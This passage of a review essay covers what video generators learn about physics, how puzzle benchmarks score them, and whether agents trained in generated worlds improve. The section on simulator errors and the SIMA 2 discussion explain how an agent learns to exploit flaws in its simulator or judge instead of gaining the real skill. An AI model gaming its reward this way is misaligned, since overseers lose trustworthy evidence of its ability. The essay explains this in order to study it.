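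A small average error can hide a missing law, because most of the swings in the clips were small and a simplified equation describes small swings well. Li and colleagues therefore tested three effects separately. A lamp should swing most strongly when the ceiling shakes near its natural frequency, and all six models reproduced this. It should stay on a circle as it rises, and five did. The most demanding effect is that wide swings take longer than narrow ones:

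$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

In this formula, $T_n$ is the period of a very small swing and $\theta_0$ is the largest angle in radians. A lamp released from 60 degrees takes about 7 percent longer per swing than one released from 10. In the training clips, this effect accounted for only 0.74 percent of the swing's squared displacement, so ignoring it would have added little to a model's error. Five of the six models still reproduced it after seeing two seconds of motion.

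The models might have copied the period from those two seconds. To check, Li and colleagues replaced the two seconds with a false swing that ended in the same position but whose period did not depend on its width. The models still slowed down for wide swings, almost as much as before. In another test, the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through a clip, which never happened in training. Wan responded accurately in 60 of 63 cases, and four of the other models each did so in 53 to 63, which replaying a stored clip would not achieve.

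Li and colleagues' results conflict most directly with those of Kang and colleagues on lamp lengths that the models had never seen. The models trained on lamps with effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and Li and colleagues tested them at 0.70 and 1.76 metres. They then worked out which length best fit each generated swing. For Wan, HunyuanVideo and one other model, that length was always outside the training range, on the correct side. Wan's typical error was at most 6.3 percent, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17 percent away. If a model had imitated the closest training example, its swings would have matched a length at the edge of the training range.

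Pretraining probably explains part of the difference, since Kang's main models had none. Li and colleagues trained two models on the lamp clips without a pretrained generator. These fitted the clips more closely than Wan did but went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, while Wan did so in all 36. Given a scene with three lamps, the two models merged the lamps into one, because every training clip had a single lamp in the middle. All six pretrained models kept the lamps separate. The lamp test was also easier than Kang's, in which the fastest balls moved 50 percent faster than any in training.

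The models learned the pendulum equation, or something that behaves like it, from thousands of clips of pendulums, so the experiment doesn't show that they had already learned it from internet video. It does show that a pretrained generator can learn a subtle regularity from examples and extend it somewhat beyond them, which Kang's results had put in doubt.

It also changes how to interpret a failure. When Li and colleagues gave the models a single picture of a lamp at 60 degrees, HunyuanVideo left it motionless in the air in every attempt. When they supplied two seconds of motion ending in the same position, the lamp swung correctly. The model could reproduce the law but could not infer from one picture that the lamp was at rest and about to fall. Only Wan did so, in three of four runs with different random noise. Many benchmarks begin from a single image, so some of the physics failures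 they record may have the same cause.

Brief events were still a weakness. When Li and colleagues trained a version of Wan on a block that rocks and hits the floor, the block in its videos lost only about a third as much speed at impact as it should have. A pendulum's equation applies in every frame, but an impact is over almost at once, so it gives the model much less to learn from.

### The dispute over understanding

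LeCun makes two separate arguments, one of which concerns evidence. As quoted by the headset maker Vive, he wrote that generating realistic video does not show that a system understands the physical world, because the space of plausible videos is very large and a generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed". Thousands of different videos could satisfy a prompt for a cup falling off a table, so generating one is much easier than predicting how a particular cup will fall.

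That is true of launch videos but not of every test. In the lamp experiment, the shaking and the lamp's length determine the motion almost completely, so only one clip is correct. Success is evidence of the kind of prediction LeCun asks for, though only within a narrow domain that the model was trained on.

The other argument, LeCun's, is that predicting pixels is the wrong objective. He accepts learning from video. According to *A Survey* (2025), a review of physical simulators and world models, he holds that people build their own models of the world largely through vision, and V-JEPA also learns from video, by predicting the missing parts. Kang's order of priority supports his argument, since a loss that favours colour over shape because colour fills more pixels is training the model on the wrong feature. Esmati's result counts against the strong form of the argument, that predicting pixels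 is hopeless, because a generator's activations separate possible from impossible events about as well as V-JEPA's do. The remaining case for V-JEPA is mostly that it may need less data and computation to reach the same ability.

In *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites Sora's mistakes as evidence that it has not learned physical laws. He calls Sora "at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks", which is different from how it works. Sora lacks the list of objects that a physics engine keeps, so things can vanish behind a wall. In *Sora’s Surreal Physics*, Marcus predicts that many of these glitches will be hard to fix because they come from the way the system reconstructs reality, not from the data.

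The mistakes show that Sora was unreliable, but not that it had learned no physics. The frozen lamp was a serious mistake, yet the model that made it could follow the pendulum equation when it had seen the lamp move. Kang's experiments also suggest that the data matter more than Marcus allows. The ball vanished when the training clips lacked a bouncing red ball, and wider coverage cut the share of rejected clips from 67 to 10 percent. Marcus's argument is stronger for situations outside the training range, where more examples of the same kind did not help Kang's models.

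Some of Sora's defenders replied that people do not compute physics either. People rely on folk physics, rough expectations that are good enough for catching a ball but often wrong in detail. Psychologists have documented such errors since around 1980, when Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew a curved path, although the ball would go straight. If a person can understand the world while making such mistakes, an inaccurate arc in a generated clip does not prove that the model lacks understanding.

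The reply that people also rely on folk physics works well against critics who demand exact equations. Joseph and colleagues note that cognitive scientists disagree about whether people run something like a physics engine or use separate rules of thumb, so the absence of an engine in a network does not settle the matter. But the reply does not account for the errors that Marcus emphasises. People misjudge curved paths, yet even infants are surprised when a hidden object disappears. A generator that draws a graceful arc and then loses the ball has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The further claim that folk physics becomes real physics with enough data fits Kang's results inside the training range but not outside it.

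A more ambitious defence is that good prediction requires a model to represent causes. Suppose a film shows a hand pushing a cup, then the cup falling. To predict such films efficiently, a model should represent the push, the edge of the table and gravity, because these explain countless films at once and no memory could hold them all separately. Motamed and colleagues present both this view and the main objection to it, which is that a system that only observes cannot distinguish what causes an event from what merely accompanies it. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain.

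Films show people intervening in the world, so learning from video is less limiting than the objection implies. If enough films show someone tampering with a barometer under a clear sky, a model that predicts rain from the barometer reading will make errors, and training will correct them. The real limit, as Brodjian and colleagues describe, is that training a model to predict favors representing a cause only where doing so improves predictions on the training data. Zidan and colleagues treat it as an open question whether passive video is enough or whether a model must act in the world to learn its dynamics. The answer may differ from one cause to another, depending on how often people have filmed themselves interfering with it.

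Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "world simulator". The philosopher Raphaël Millière's 2024 essay *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?* distinguishes stronger and weaker meanings. In the strong sense, a world simulator has an internal model of objects and forces and runs it forward in time, as some psychologists believe people do. Sora fits this poorly, because it refines all the frames of a clip together rather than calculating each moment from the one before. In a weaker sense, a world simulator represents properties of a scene, such as its three-dimensional layout, and uses them to generate the picture. Experiments on Sora's internal activations could test whether it does this.

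Esmati's results fit the weaker sense, although Brodjian's show why a probe alone cannot establish it. The adapted models in the lamp experiment come closer to the strong sense, because they generate video two seconds at a time and must carry the lamp's position and speed from one segment to the next. Genie does the same frame by frame. But a model could produce the next frames by shifting and refining pictures, as the Rayworld model seems to, without representing a lamp as an object.

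### What would count against each side

LeCun's argument about evidence rests on logic, so impressive clips can't refute it, but his argument about objectives can be tested. Researchers could train a generator and a V-JEPA model on the same videos with the same amount of computation, then compare how well each predicts speeds and combinations outside the training set. If the generator did as well or better, LeCun's case would be seriously weakened. If it needed many times more data to reach the same accuracy, his case would be largely right.

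Marcus's prediction would be proved wrong if the share of clips with vanishing or merging objects fell close to zero, even in unfamiliar scenes, as developers added data. The count would have to include every clip, not a selection, and the model would have to work without a stored list of objects or a second model supervising it. Even a near-zero share from Genie 4 would not disprove the prediction, because Gemini supervises Genie 4.

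The view that prediction produces causal knowledge would be weakened if larger and more varied training kept improving ordinary forecasts but models still predicted the effects of interventions incorrectly. For instance, a model might predict storms well from unedited footage but still show rain whenever someone pushes a barometer needle. Researchers could also test the view by editing a model's internal state. If they could read a ball's position from the internal state of every large generator but never found a way to move the ball by changing the encoded position, the models would probably be using something else to produce their pictures.

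If a model has something like human intuition, as the defence based on folk physics holds, it should rarely lose track of a hidden object and should most often go wrong where people do, as with the ball leaving the curved tube. Researchers could test this by giving a model and a group of people the opening seconds of the same clips and comparing their errors.

A variant of the lamp experiment could also test what generators learn from internet video alone. Researchers could give an unmodified generator two seconds of real footage of a pendulum swinging widely, have it continue the video, and check whether the period is about 7 percent longer than for a narrow swing. The six models failed to produce a normal swing before their extra training, but the plain black background and unusual inputs may have hurt their performance. Success with ordinary footage would be hard to explain as imitation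 of a nearby example, since few people have filmed the same pendulum at both widths.

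## Whether video generators can solve problems by drawing the answer

Video generators can solve some visual puzzles from a prompt alone, but not reliably. On four tests published in 2026, the best commercial video models scored between 40 and 55 out of 100. Part of their success may come from a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before the video generator receives it.

### The comparison with early language models

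*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) made the fullest case that video models are becoming general-purpose. Language researchers used to build separate programs to translate, summarise and answer questions. Large models trained to continue text from the web replaced most of these programs, because users could describe a new task in the prompt. Machine vision still relies on specialised programs, such as Segment Anything for outlining objects and YOLO for detecting them. Wiedemer and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, expect models trained to continue video to replace most of these in the same way.

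In these tests, Veo 3 receives a picture and an instruction, then generates an eight-second video with the picture as its first frame. In the maze task, the picture shows a red circle, a green circle and white corridors, and the instruction is to make the red circle slide along the white path and stop on the green circle. Software checks whether the red circle crossed a wall. In the symmetry task, Veo has to reflect a coloured pattern across the middle of a grid, and every cell must be correct.

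The study covers 18,384 videos. For 62 tasks, ranging from removing blur to using tools, the researchers generated 12 videos each and judged the results themselves. They measured seven other tasks more carefully. Veo 3 found a valid path through 78 percent of 5 × 5 mazes within ten tries, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 2 produced the right number about as often as chance would, while Veo 3 reached 93 percent within ten tries. Veo 3 could also complete visual analogies involving changes of colour or size. It did worse than random guessing on analogies involving rotation or reflection, so its errors there were systematic.

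"Zero-shot" here means that nobody trained Veo for the task. Veo may still have seen similar examples, since web video probably includes animations of mazes being solved. Veo 3 also outlined objects better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, and Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that this is because green screens are common in video. This exposure makes "never trained for" a weaker claim than it sounds, but it does not undermine the comparison with language models, which have the same advantage with text.

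### What ten tries measure

Counting a maze as solved if any of ten videos is correct makes a model look more reliable than it is. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

With a success rate of $p = 0.15$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 0.80. A model that fails 85 percent of the time therefore scores about 80 percent if one success in ten attempts counts as solving the problem.

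Veo 3's score of 78 percent in ten tries could come from a success rate of only 14 percent per try, if all the mazes were equally hard. The rate could also be as high as 78 percent, if Veo 3 always solved some mazes and never solved the rest. That is unlikely, because Wiedemer and colleagues report that results generally improved substantially between one try and ten. The improvement over Veo 2 is large either way.

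The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because someone guessing at random among three options would be right at least once in ten tries 98 percent of the time. The main result for the analogies therefore uses a single try.

Wiedemer and colleagues also report scores for the best frame in each video as well as the last. Veo often keeps animating a scene after finishing the task, so the last frame can be wrong even if an earlier one was right. But a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which frame is best.

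Ten tries are useful when answers are easy to check, as they are for a maze. Without a checker, a user can generate several videos and take the most common answer. Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Video*, tried this with Sora 2 on one geometry puzzle. Accuracy rose from 68 percent with one video to 90 percent with a vote among five. Voting helps only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one.

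### Larger tests with stricter scoring

*Reasoning via Video* (2025), a study of maze solving, criticised early tests for relying on manual inspection or coarse scores that ignored the path a model took. Later tests have more puzzles and check more of each video.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) contains 150 kinds of puzzle and about a million training clips. Programs create each puzzle with its solution, so other programs can score the generated videos by fixed rules. The test has five puzzles from each of 100 kinds. People scored 0.974 out of 1, compared with 0.546 for Sora 2 and 0.480 for Veo 3.1.

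These scores include partial credit. In one puzzle, a dot has to collect a key in a maze and take it to the door of the same colour. Moving through the maze is worth 30 percent of the score, collecting the key 35 percent, reaching the right door 25 percent and doing these steps in the right order 10 percent. A video in which the dot collects the key but never reaches a door can still score 65 percent. Sora 2 therefore solved at most 55 percent of the puzzles completely, and probably fewer.

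Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, tested predictions closer to everyday life. Each of their 436 cases has a starting picture and a question, such as what happens after a person lets go of something or what date a calendar will show tomorrow. The video generator has to show the answer. One AI model then watches the video and answers several questions about it, and another compares those answers with the expected ones. If $A$ is the share of all questions answered correctly, and $D$ is the average for questions about the order of events and their causes, the score is

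$$A^{0.8}\,D^{0.2} = A\left(\frac{D}{A}\right)^{0.2}$$

Seedance 2.0 had the highest score of the 11 models, 0.398, based on an $A$ of 0.412 and a $D/A$ of 0.84. On logic puzzles it scored only 0.317, and no other model did better. The formula penalises a faulty process only lightly. For the open model with the lowest $D/A$, 0.54, the penalty was about 12 percent.

Fifteen people also rated a sample of the videos. The ranking based on their preferences correlated closely with the automatic one (0.955). This supports the order of the models but does not show how a person would score on the same questions.

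*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) penalized a faulty process more severely. It used realistic pictures for 27 tasks, such as untying a knot, and multiplied a score for reaching the goal by a score for obeying the rules. A nearly motionless video breaks few rules but scores low because it makes little progress. The benchmark included a task only if at least one current model solved an easy version and at least one failed, so the general level of the scores partly reflects how the tasks were chosen.

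The table puts these results on a scale of 0 to 100 and adds results from *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the video reasoning suite. *VBVR-Pro* has 300 kinds of puzzle, many of them harder. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Seedance 2.0 | Sora 2 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.2 | Wan 2.2 after training on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* | – | 54.6 | 48.0 | 37.1 | 68.5 |
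| Wu and colleagues | 39.8 | 34.3 | 35.3 (fast version) | 17.5 | – |
| He and colleagues | 51.0 | 36.7 | 32.0 | 21.6 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9 | – | 30.9 | 18.2 | 67.0 |

### What training on puzzles carried over

The video reasoning suite includes the trained version of Wan 2.2 to test whether training on some kinds of puzzle helps with others. Training raised the model's score from 0.412 to 0.760 on new puzzles of the kinds it was trained on. Some of what it learned carried over to other kinds, where its score rose from 0.329 to 0.610.

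Increasing the number of training clips from 200,000 to 500,000 did not improve the score on new kinds of puzzle, which went from 0.611 to 0.610 and remained 15 points below the score on familiar kinds. Kang's experiments with simulated balls also suggested that variety matters more than quantity, and Xu and colleagues tested this by training Wan on 250 kinds of puzzle instead of 100. On *V-ReasonBench*, a separate set of puzzles, the original model scored 10.2, the version trained on 100 kinds scored 18.1, and the version trained on 250 kinds scored 38.2. Gains on other outside tests ranged from 3 to 27 points.

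However, training on more kinds of puzzles did not close the gap between familiar and new ones. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the model trained on more kinds scored 0.808 on familiar puzzles and 0.532 on new ones. Seedance 2.0, a commercial model that they had not trained, scored 0.547 on the same new puzzles. A stronger general video model did about as well on unfamiliar puzzles as a weaker one trained on a million practice examples.

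Some of the improvement may come from learning to leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Before training, Wan often changed the layout or replaced objects, which makes an answer wrong even if the main action is right. Similarly, when asked to delete one symbol, Sora 2 deleted it and then rearranged the others. *V-ReasonBench* (2025) describes an early Seedance model that added textures and objects to plain puzzles, perhaps because most of its training footage was visually rich.

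Two other results support this explanation. After training on the first suite, Wan produced less motion in ordinary videos, and its score on a standard measure fell from 0.53 to 0.41. In *Apple-π*, training raised the model's score for reproducing the numbers written on a picture from 0.645 to 0.923. Its score for generating the correct motion rose only from 0.149 to 0.201, and the trained model almost never identified the right physical law. Puzzle scores may therefore understate what an untrained model could work out, and a gain from training may overstate how much its reasoning has improved.

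The trained models do more than memorise layouts, though. When Xu and colleagues flipped or rotated the pictures for another puzzle-trained model, SenseNova-U1, and changed words such as "left" to match, its score fell only from 0.638 to 0.613.

### Correct endings reached by impossible steps

A video can reach the right final picture through impossible steps. In the maze tests of *MMGR* (2025), Veo 3 reached the target in 51 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the kind of maze, but its overall scores were 39 to 52 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator reached the target in 73 to 90 percent of cases, but it mostly did so by redrawing the maze to create a path, and its score for valid solutions was close to zero.

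Rules can be harder to define when the process is more than a path. In one puzzle in the video reasoning suite, the model must try several pieces in a gap, cross out the wrong ones and stop at the right one. The trained Wan model sometimes showed a convincing series of trials unrelated to its choice, then placed the correct piece, which would earn full marks if only the last frame were scored.

AI judges often miss such errors. In one puzzle, a video changed the sizes and colours of rings that should have stayed the same, and AI judges still gave it scores as high as 0.93. When Xu and colleagues asked six AI models to rate the same videos twice, the models changed 55 to 93 percent of their scores. Fixed rules give the same result every time, but they match human opinion only moderately better. They agreed with individual human votes about 60 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for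 the best AI judge, GPT-5.5. People agreed with one another 77 percent of the time.

### How much the prompt rewriter contributes

Many commercial services use a language model to expand a user's prompt before the video generator starts. This rewriter may only describe the lighting, but it may also solve the puzzle and add the solution to the prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that Google's service uses a rewriter and that it probably solved their Sudoku puzzles. In *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025), Veo 3.0 solved every Sudoku but only 47 percent of the puzzles overall, which fits this explanation.

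Alibaba's Wan 2.5 lets users turn the rewriter off, so Tong and colleagues could test how much it contributed. Wan's videos ended with the correct answer to 78 percent of a set of school mathematics problems with the rewriter on, and to none with it off. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 74 percent to zero.

Sora 2 gave the correct spoken answer to 99 percent of the mathematics problems, but it may use a language model to rewrite prompts, which users can't turn off. Tong and colleagues examined the written working in 115 videos in which Sora 2 answered text-based questions correctly. Only 14 percent showed fully correct working, and in 43 percent the working was unreadable or wrong. This is easier to explain if a language model supplied the answers than if the video generator reached them by writing out the steps.

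The rewriter accounts for less of the performance on visual puzzles, though still a good deal. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Wan 2.5 on the same puzzles from *V-ReasonBench* with and without a rewriter. The model scored 31.3 without one, 41.1 with its built-in rewriter and 51.2 with one that Luo and colleagues had trained for the purpose. Their rewriter, a fairly small model with eight billion parameters, looks at the picture, works out a solution and writes instructions for the generator. On spatial puzzles, it raised the score of the older Wan 2.2 from 1.3 to 36.3. The video network was the same in each comparison, so the gains came from better prompts alone, as in some of the physics tests.

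About half the puzzles went unsolved even with a good rewriter, so carrying out a solution in pictures is difficult in itself. *RULER-Bench* (2025) reports that prompts describing the expected result helped Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 substantially, but both still broke the rules. In Wu and colleagues' tests, explicit hints raised Sora 2's accuracy from 35 to 45 percent.

There is also evidence that some of the reasoning happens during video generation. Wiedemer and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, on the mazes, the symmetry puzzles and a robot navigation task. It could not reliably solve them, so a prompt rewriter is probably not the source of Veo 3's answers. This check covers only a few of the study's tasks, but they are among the most important for the claim about reasoning. The gains from training Wan on puzzles are also hard to attribute to a rewriter,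 because the training changed only the video generator.

The SenseNova-U1 experiments support the same conclusion. This model produces a series of pictures and short texts as it works. When Xu and colleagues replaced the intermediate texts with contradictory ones, its score fell from 0.638 to 0.530. When they removed the intermediate pictures, it fell to 0.099. This may exaggerate the effect, because the model was never trained with pictures missing. But a version trained with meaningless text between the pictures scored 0.629, almost as high as the original, so the written reasoning added very little on these puzzles.

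### Language models on the same puzzles

Tong and colleagues gave the same visual puzzles to Sora 2 and to three leading language models of 2025 that accept images. The models were strong on different tasks, but their averages over all the visual tasks were close: Sora 2 scored 40.4 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.3, GPT-5 42.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43.8.

Sora 2 did best on 1,050 puzzles that require judging geometry by eye, such as where a reflected ray of light will land. It scored 40.2 percent, ahead of Claude at 35.1 percent, when its answer was taken as the most common one across the frames of each video. With only the last frame, it scored 33.4 percent and came second. It also solved 13 percent of the mazes, while none of the language models solved any. The language models were better at most puzzles that involve finding a pattern. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out an abstract rule from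 a few examples, Sora 2 scored 1.3 percent and Claude 5.3 percent. Sora 2 was also far behind on competition mathematics, even though a rewriter may have helped it.

The maze result depends on how the puzzle is presented. In the study by Wiedemer and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro generally struggled with pictures of mazes. It did better than Veo 3 on small mazes typed out as characters, although Veo 3 was ahead on 9 × 9 grids. On small mazes, then, Gemini struggled mainly with reading the picture rather than planning the route. A language model that can read the layout can also write a short search program that solves a maze of any practical size, with much less computation than generating ten videos. Drawing the answer is most useful when a problem is hard to put into words or symbols, such as whether a sofa will fit around a corner. But Veo 3 failed a similar task in the study, which was to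 plan how to move a sofa between rooms through a small door.

### How far the analogy holds

Wiedemer and colleagues raise the prospect of a "GPT-3 moment for vision", referring to the 2020 language model that could attempt many tasks from a prompt. Veo 3 supports the comparison by doing many things moderately well. On edge detection it scored 0.77 with ten tries, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised program, and GPT-3 was also worse than specialised programs on many tasks. Both models are sensitive to how a prompt is worded. On one set of symmetry puzzles, Veo 3's success rate was 64 percentage points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

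GPT-3 was best known for learning from a few examples in its prompt, and the evidence that video models can do this is weaker. Tong and colleagues tested Sora 2 on 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles, giving it either one worked example per puzzle or all of them. Giving it all the examples helped only a little, raising the number of answers with at least 65 percent of the pixels right from 95 to 130.

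Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to a language model before the further training that made such models useful assistants, and they expect training with automatic checkers to improve it. Xu and colleagues have since tried this on a smaller version of Wan that had already been trained on puzzles, rewarding videos that satisfied the scoring rules. Its score on new kinds of puzzle rose from 0.300 to 0.377, compared with 0.328 after ordinary training on the same examples. This supports the prediction, though the gain is modest.

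The analogy between video generators and language models is weakest on how the reasoning happens. Language models solve harder problems by writing out intermediate steps, called chain of thought. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that video generators do something similar from frame to frame, which they call a chain of frames. But a generator like Sora does not produce its frames one after another, and *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) finds that the reasoning happens mainly over the denoising steps. When Xu and colleagues decoded the unfinished videos, several possible routes through a maze appeared in the early steps, and only one remained in the later steps.

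A language model can write more steps when a problem is harder, and can notice a mistake and go back. A video generator normally uses a fixed number of denoising steps, and a longer clip adds frames but not steps. He and colleagues found that later steps mostly refine the model's early guess instead of correcting it. Training may be able to change this. Before the reward-based training, Wan kept its first wrong answer to one colour puzzle until the end. After the training, it still began with the wrong answer but switched towards the right one at the sixth of 30 steps.

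The GPT-3 comparison also applies only to vision, not to intelligence in general. A video model that could outline any object, repair any photograph and complete any pattern would replace much of today's vision software, but it could still depend on a language model for arithmetic. Mazes and other planning puzzles are a better test of whether drawing can serve as a general way of thinking, and the models are still much less reliable than people on these puzzles.

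## Whether generated worlds produce better agents and robots

Agents that practised in generated worlds have become better at navigating other generated worlds and at playing Minecraft, and a humanoid robot has learned some simple new skills from generated video. But no published experiment shows that practising inside a general interactive world model such as Genie makes a robot better at any real-world task.

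Google DeepMind's main argument for Genie depends on that kind of transfer. In the abstract of a 2025 talk on Genie 3, Philip Ball and Stephen Spencer call world models a stepping stone to AGI and describe training agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". This requires that generated worlds supply enough useful practice, that agents become more capable through it, and that their skills carry over to reality. Poor scores on physics and maze tests do not refute the argument, because the worlds only have to be good enough to learn from.

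### What an agent can practise

Genie can generate almost any number of places from descriptions, but agents can do far fewer things in them. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, note that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one generic "interact" button, so they could not compare it with models of Minecraft, which need a full keyboard and mouse. With Genie 3's controls, an agent can learn to walk to a door but can hardly learn to lay a table. Drift and the session limit of a few minutes also rule out long tasks.

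Training an agent through practice requires a way to tell whether it has succeeded. Genie, unlike a game engine, has no list of objects to check, so a person or another model has to judge success from the video.

Developers still describe large-scale training in generated worlds as a plan. Hadsell and colleagues list it among Genie 4's future applications. NVIDIA's technical report *Cosmos 3* (2026) calls complex training environments a long-term aim and offers generated training videos in the meantime.

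### SIMA 2 practising in Genie 3

At the launch of Genie 3, Google DeepMind showed its agent SIMA acting in generated worlds, but not training in them. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) then reported training a newer version in such worlds. SIMA 2 is a small Gemini model that takes the screen image as input and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. It had already been trained on recordings of people playing video games and through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that leads to success as an agent tries tasks. Without this earlier training, the same kind of Gemini model completed only 3.2 percent of the tasks in the training games.

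The team gave SIMA 2 tasks in city scenes generated by Genie 3, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Another Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on its own scored attempts. The team then tested it in generated natural scenes, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in natural scenes.

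This is evidence that practice in generated worlds can improve an agent, and that the improvement carries over to new scenes. But the tasks were mostly navigation, and Genie 3 generated the test scenes as well as the training scenes. Gemini also did all the scoring, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what Gemini scores highly.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had kept out of the agent's earlier training. By Gemini's scoring, SIMA 2 at first succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and on all of them after several rounds of practice. In a second experiment, Gemini also proposed the tasks, and the resulting agent got much further through the game than the original, building a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence of improvement because progress in the game can be checked without relying on Gemini's scoring. The Genie experiment had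 no such check, and the team did not compare it with the same amount of practice in ordinary games. The experiment therefore does not show whether SIMA 2 learned anything from generated worlds that it could not have learned from games.

SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research simulators, but it could navigate Genie 3's photorealistic scenes before it practised in them. An agent's skills can evidently transfer to scenes that look very different from those it trained in. Transferring them to a robot is harder, because a robot has to keep its balance, whereas SIMA 2's character walks forward when SIMA 2 presses a key.

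### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft diamond

Dreamer 4, an agent also developed at Google DeepMind, practised inside a world model of Minecraft and was then tested in the actual game, which it had never played during training. Hafner and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter world model on 2,541 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The hardest goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

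The world model first learned to predict frames from earlier frames and actions. Hafner and colleagues then trained added parts of the network to imitate the recorded players and to predict the reward for each of 20 tasks. In the last stage, the agent started from a recorded moment and acted in play that the model imagined, while reinforcement learning adjusted its choices to increase the predicted reward:

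$$\sum_{n \ge 0} \gamma^n\, r_{t+n}, \qquad \gamma = 0.997$$

Here $r_{t+n}$ is the reward $n$ steps ahead, and $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. At 20 steps per second, a reward's weight halves with every 11.5 seconds of delay and falls below 3 percent after a minute. Imagined practice therefore taught the agent mainly how to finish its current task. The researchers supplied a fixed list of the tasks that lead to a diamond, in order.

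Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour episodes, each starting in a new random Minecraft world with an empty inventory. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found diamonds in 0.7 percent (seven episodes). The strongest baseline was an agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained image and text model. This agent was trained to imitate the same recordings that Dreamer 4 learned from. It made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of episodes and never found a diamond. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube footage, rarely got beyond making sticks.

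Hafner and colleagues separated two causes of the gap between 29 and 11 percent. An agent that used the world model's internal representations but only imitated players did better than the one built on Gemma 3, so learning to predict video had taught the network something useful for acting. Practice inside the world model then raised success rates further, most of all for the hardest items.

Dreamer 4 shows that skills learned in a generated world can carry over to the world it imitates, at least when the model was trained on thousands of hours of video from that world. Live practice remains a strong alternative where it is possible. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which describes the previous Dreamer, reports that every agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps of live play, without any human recordings, though with simpler crafting commands.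 Practice in a generated world is most useful where live practice is slow or dangerous, as it is for robots.

### How an agent exploits a simulator's errors

An agent can learn to exploit flaws in the world it trains in, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers did in their generated version of Doom. Let $\pi$ be a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and let $J(\pi)$ be its true success rate. The simulator reports

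$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi)$$

where $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that policy. For two policies, the reported difference is

$$\hat J(\pi_1) - \hat J(\pi_2) = \big[J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2)\big] + \big[\varepsilon(\pi_1) - \varepsilon(\pi_2)\big]$$

A slightly inaccurate simulator can rank policies correctly while getting all their success rates wrong. If it underestimates every policy's success rate by 20 points, the errors cancel when two policies are compared, and the better one still scores higher. The order changes only when the errors favour the worse policy by more than the true gap.

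Training is different because it searches for the policy with the highest $\hat J$, and a large positive error raises $\hat J$ just as real skill does. Suppose a careful grip lifts a real cup 60 percent of the time and swiping a hand past the cup never does, but in the simulator the cup sticks to the hand in 90 percent of swipes. An engineer who compares two careful policies won't notice this error because neither policy swipes. An agent in training will eventually swipe by accident, earn a reward and swipe more often. Further training then makes it worse at lifting real cups while its score in the simulator keeps rising.

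An error in a generated world ruins training when the agent can trigger it and is rewarded for doing so. Hafner and colleagues found that Oasis, an earlier generated version of Minecraft, added large structures after people placed only a few blocks. An agent rewarded for building a wall in Oasis could learn to place three blocks and wait for the rest to appear. Human players completed 5 of 16 test tasks in Oasis, compared with 14 in Dreamer 4's world model.

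In training, Hafner and colleagues also penalised the agent for straying far from the recorded players' behaviour, which kept it mostly in situations the model had seen. They trained the model's predictions on an ordinary mix of recordings, because a model trained mainly on successful clips might show success whatever the agent did. They also kept the task description from influencing the predicted world, so that an instruction to mine iron could not make iron appear. The results in the real game suggest that these precautions worked, though the penalty also limits how far an agent can improve on the people it learned from.

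### Ranking robot policies in a Veo simulator

Robotics developers have to compare many versions of a policy, and real trials are slow. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings so that policies could be tested without the real robot. Given a picture of the scene and the arm positions a policy has chosen, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would see next. The policy then uses the generated frames to choose the next arm positions.

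The study compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. It used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. People judged the eight-second generated clips. The researchers repeated the tests on real robots, and the whole study includes more than 1,600 real trials.

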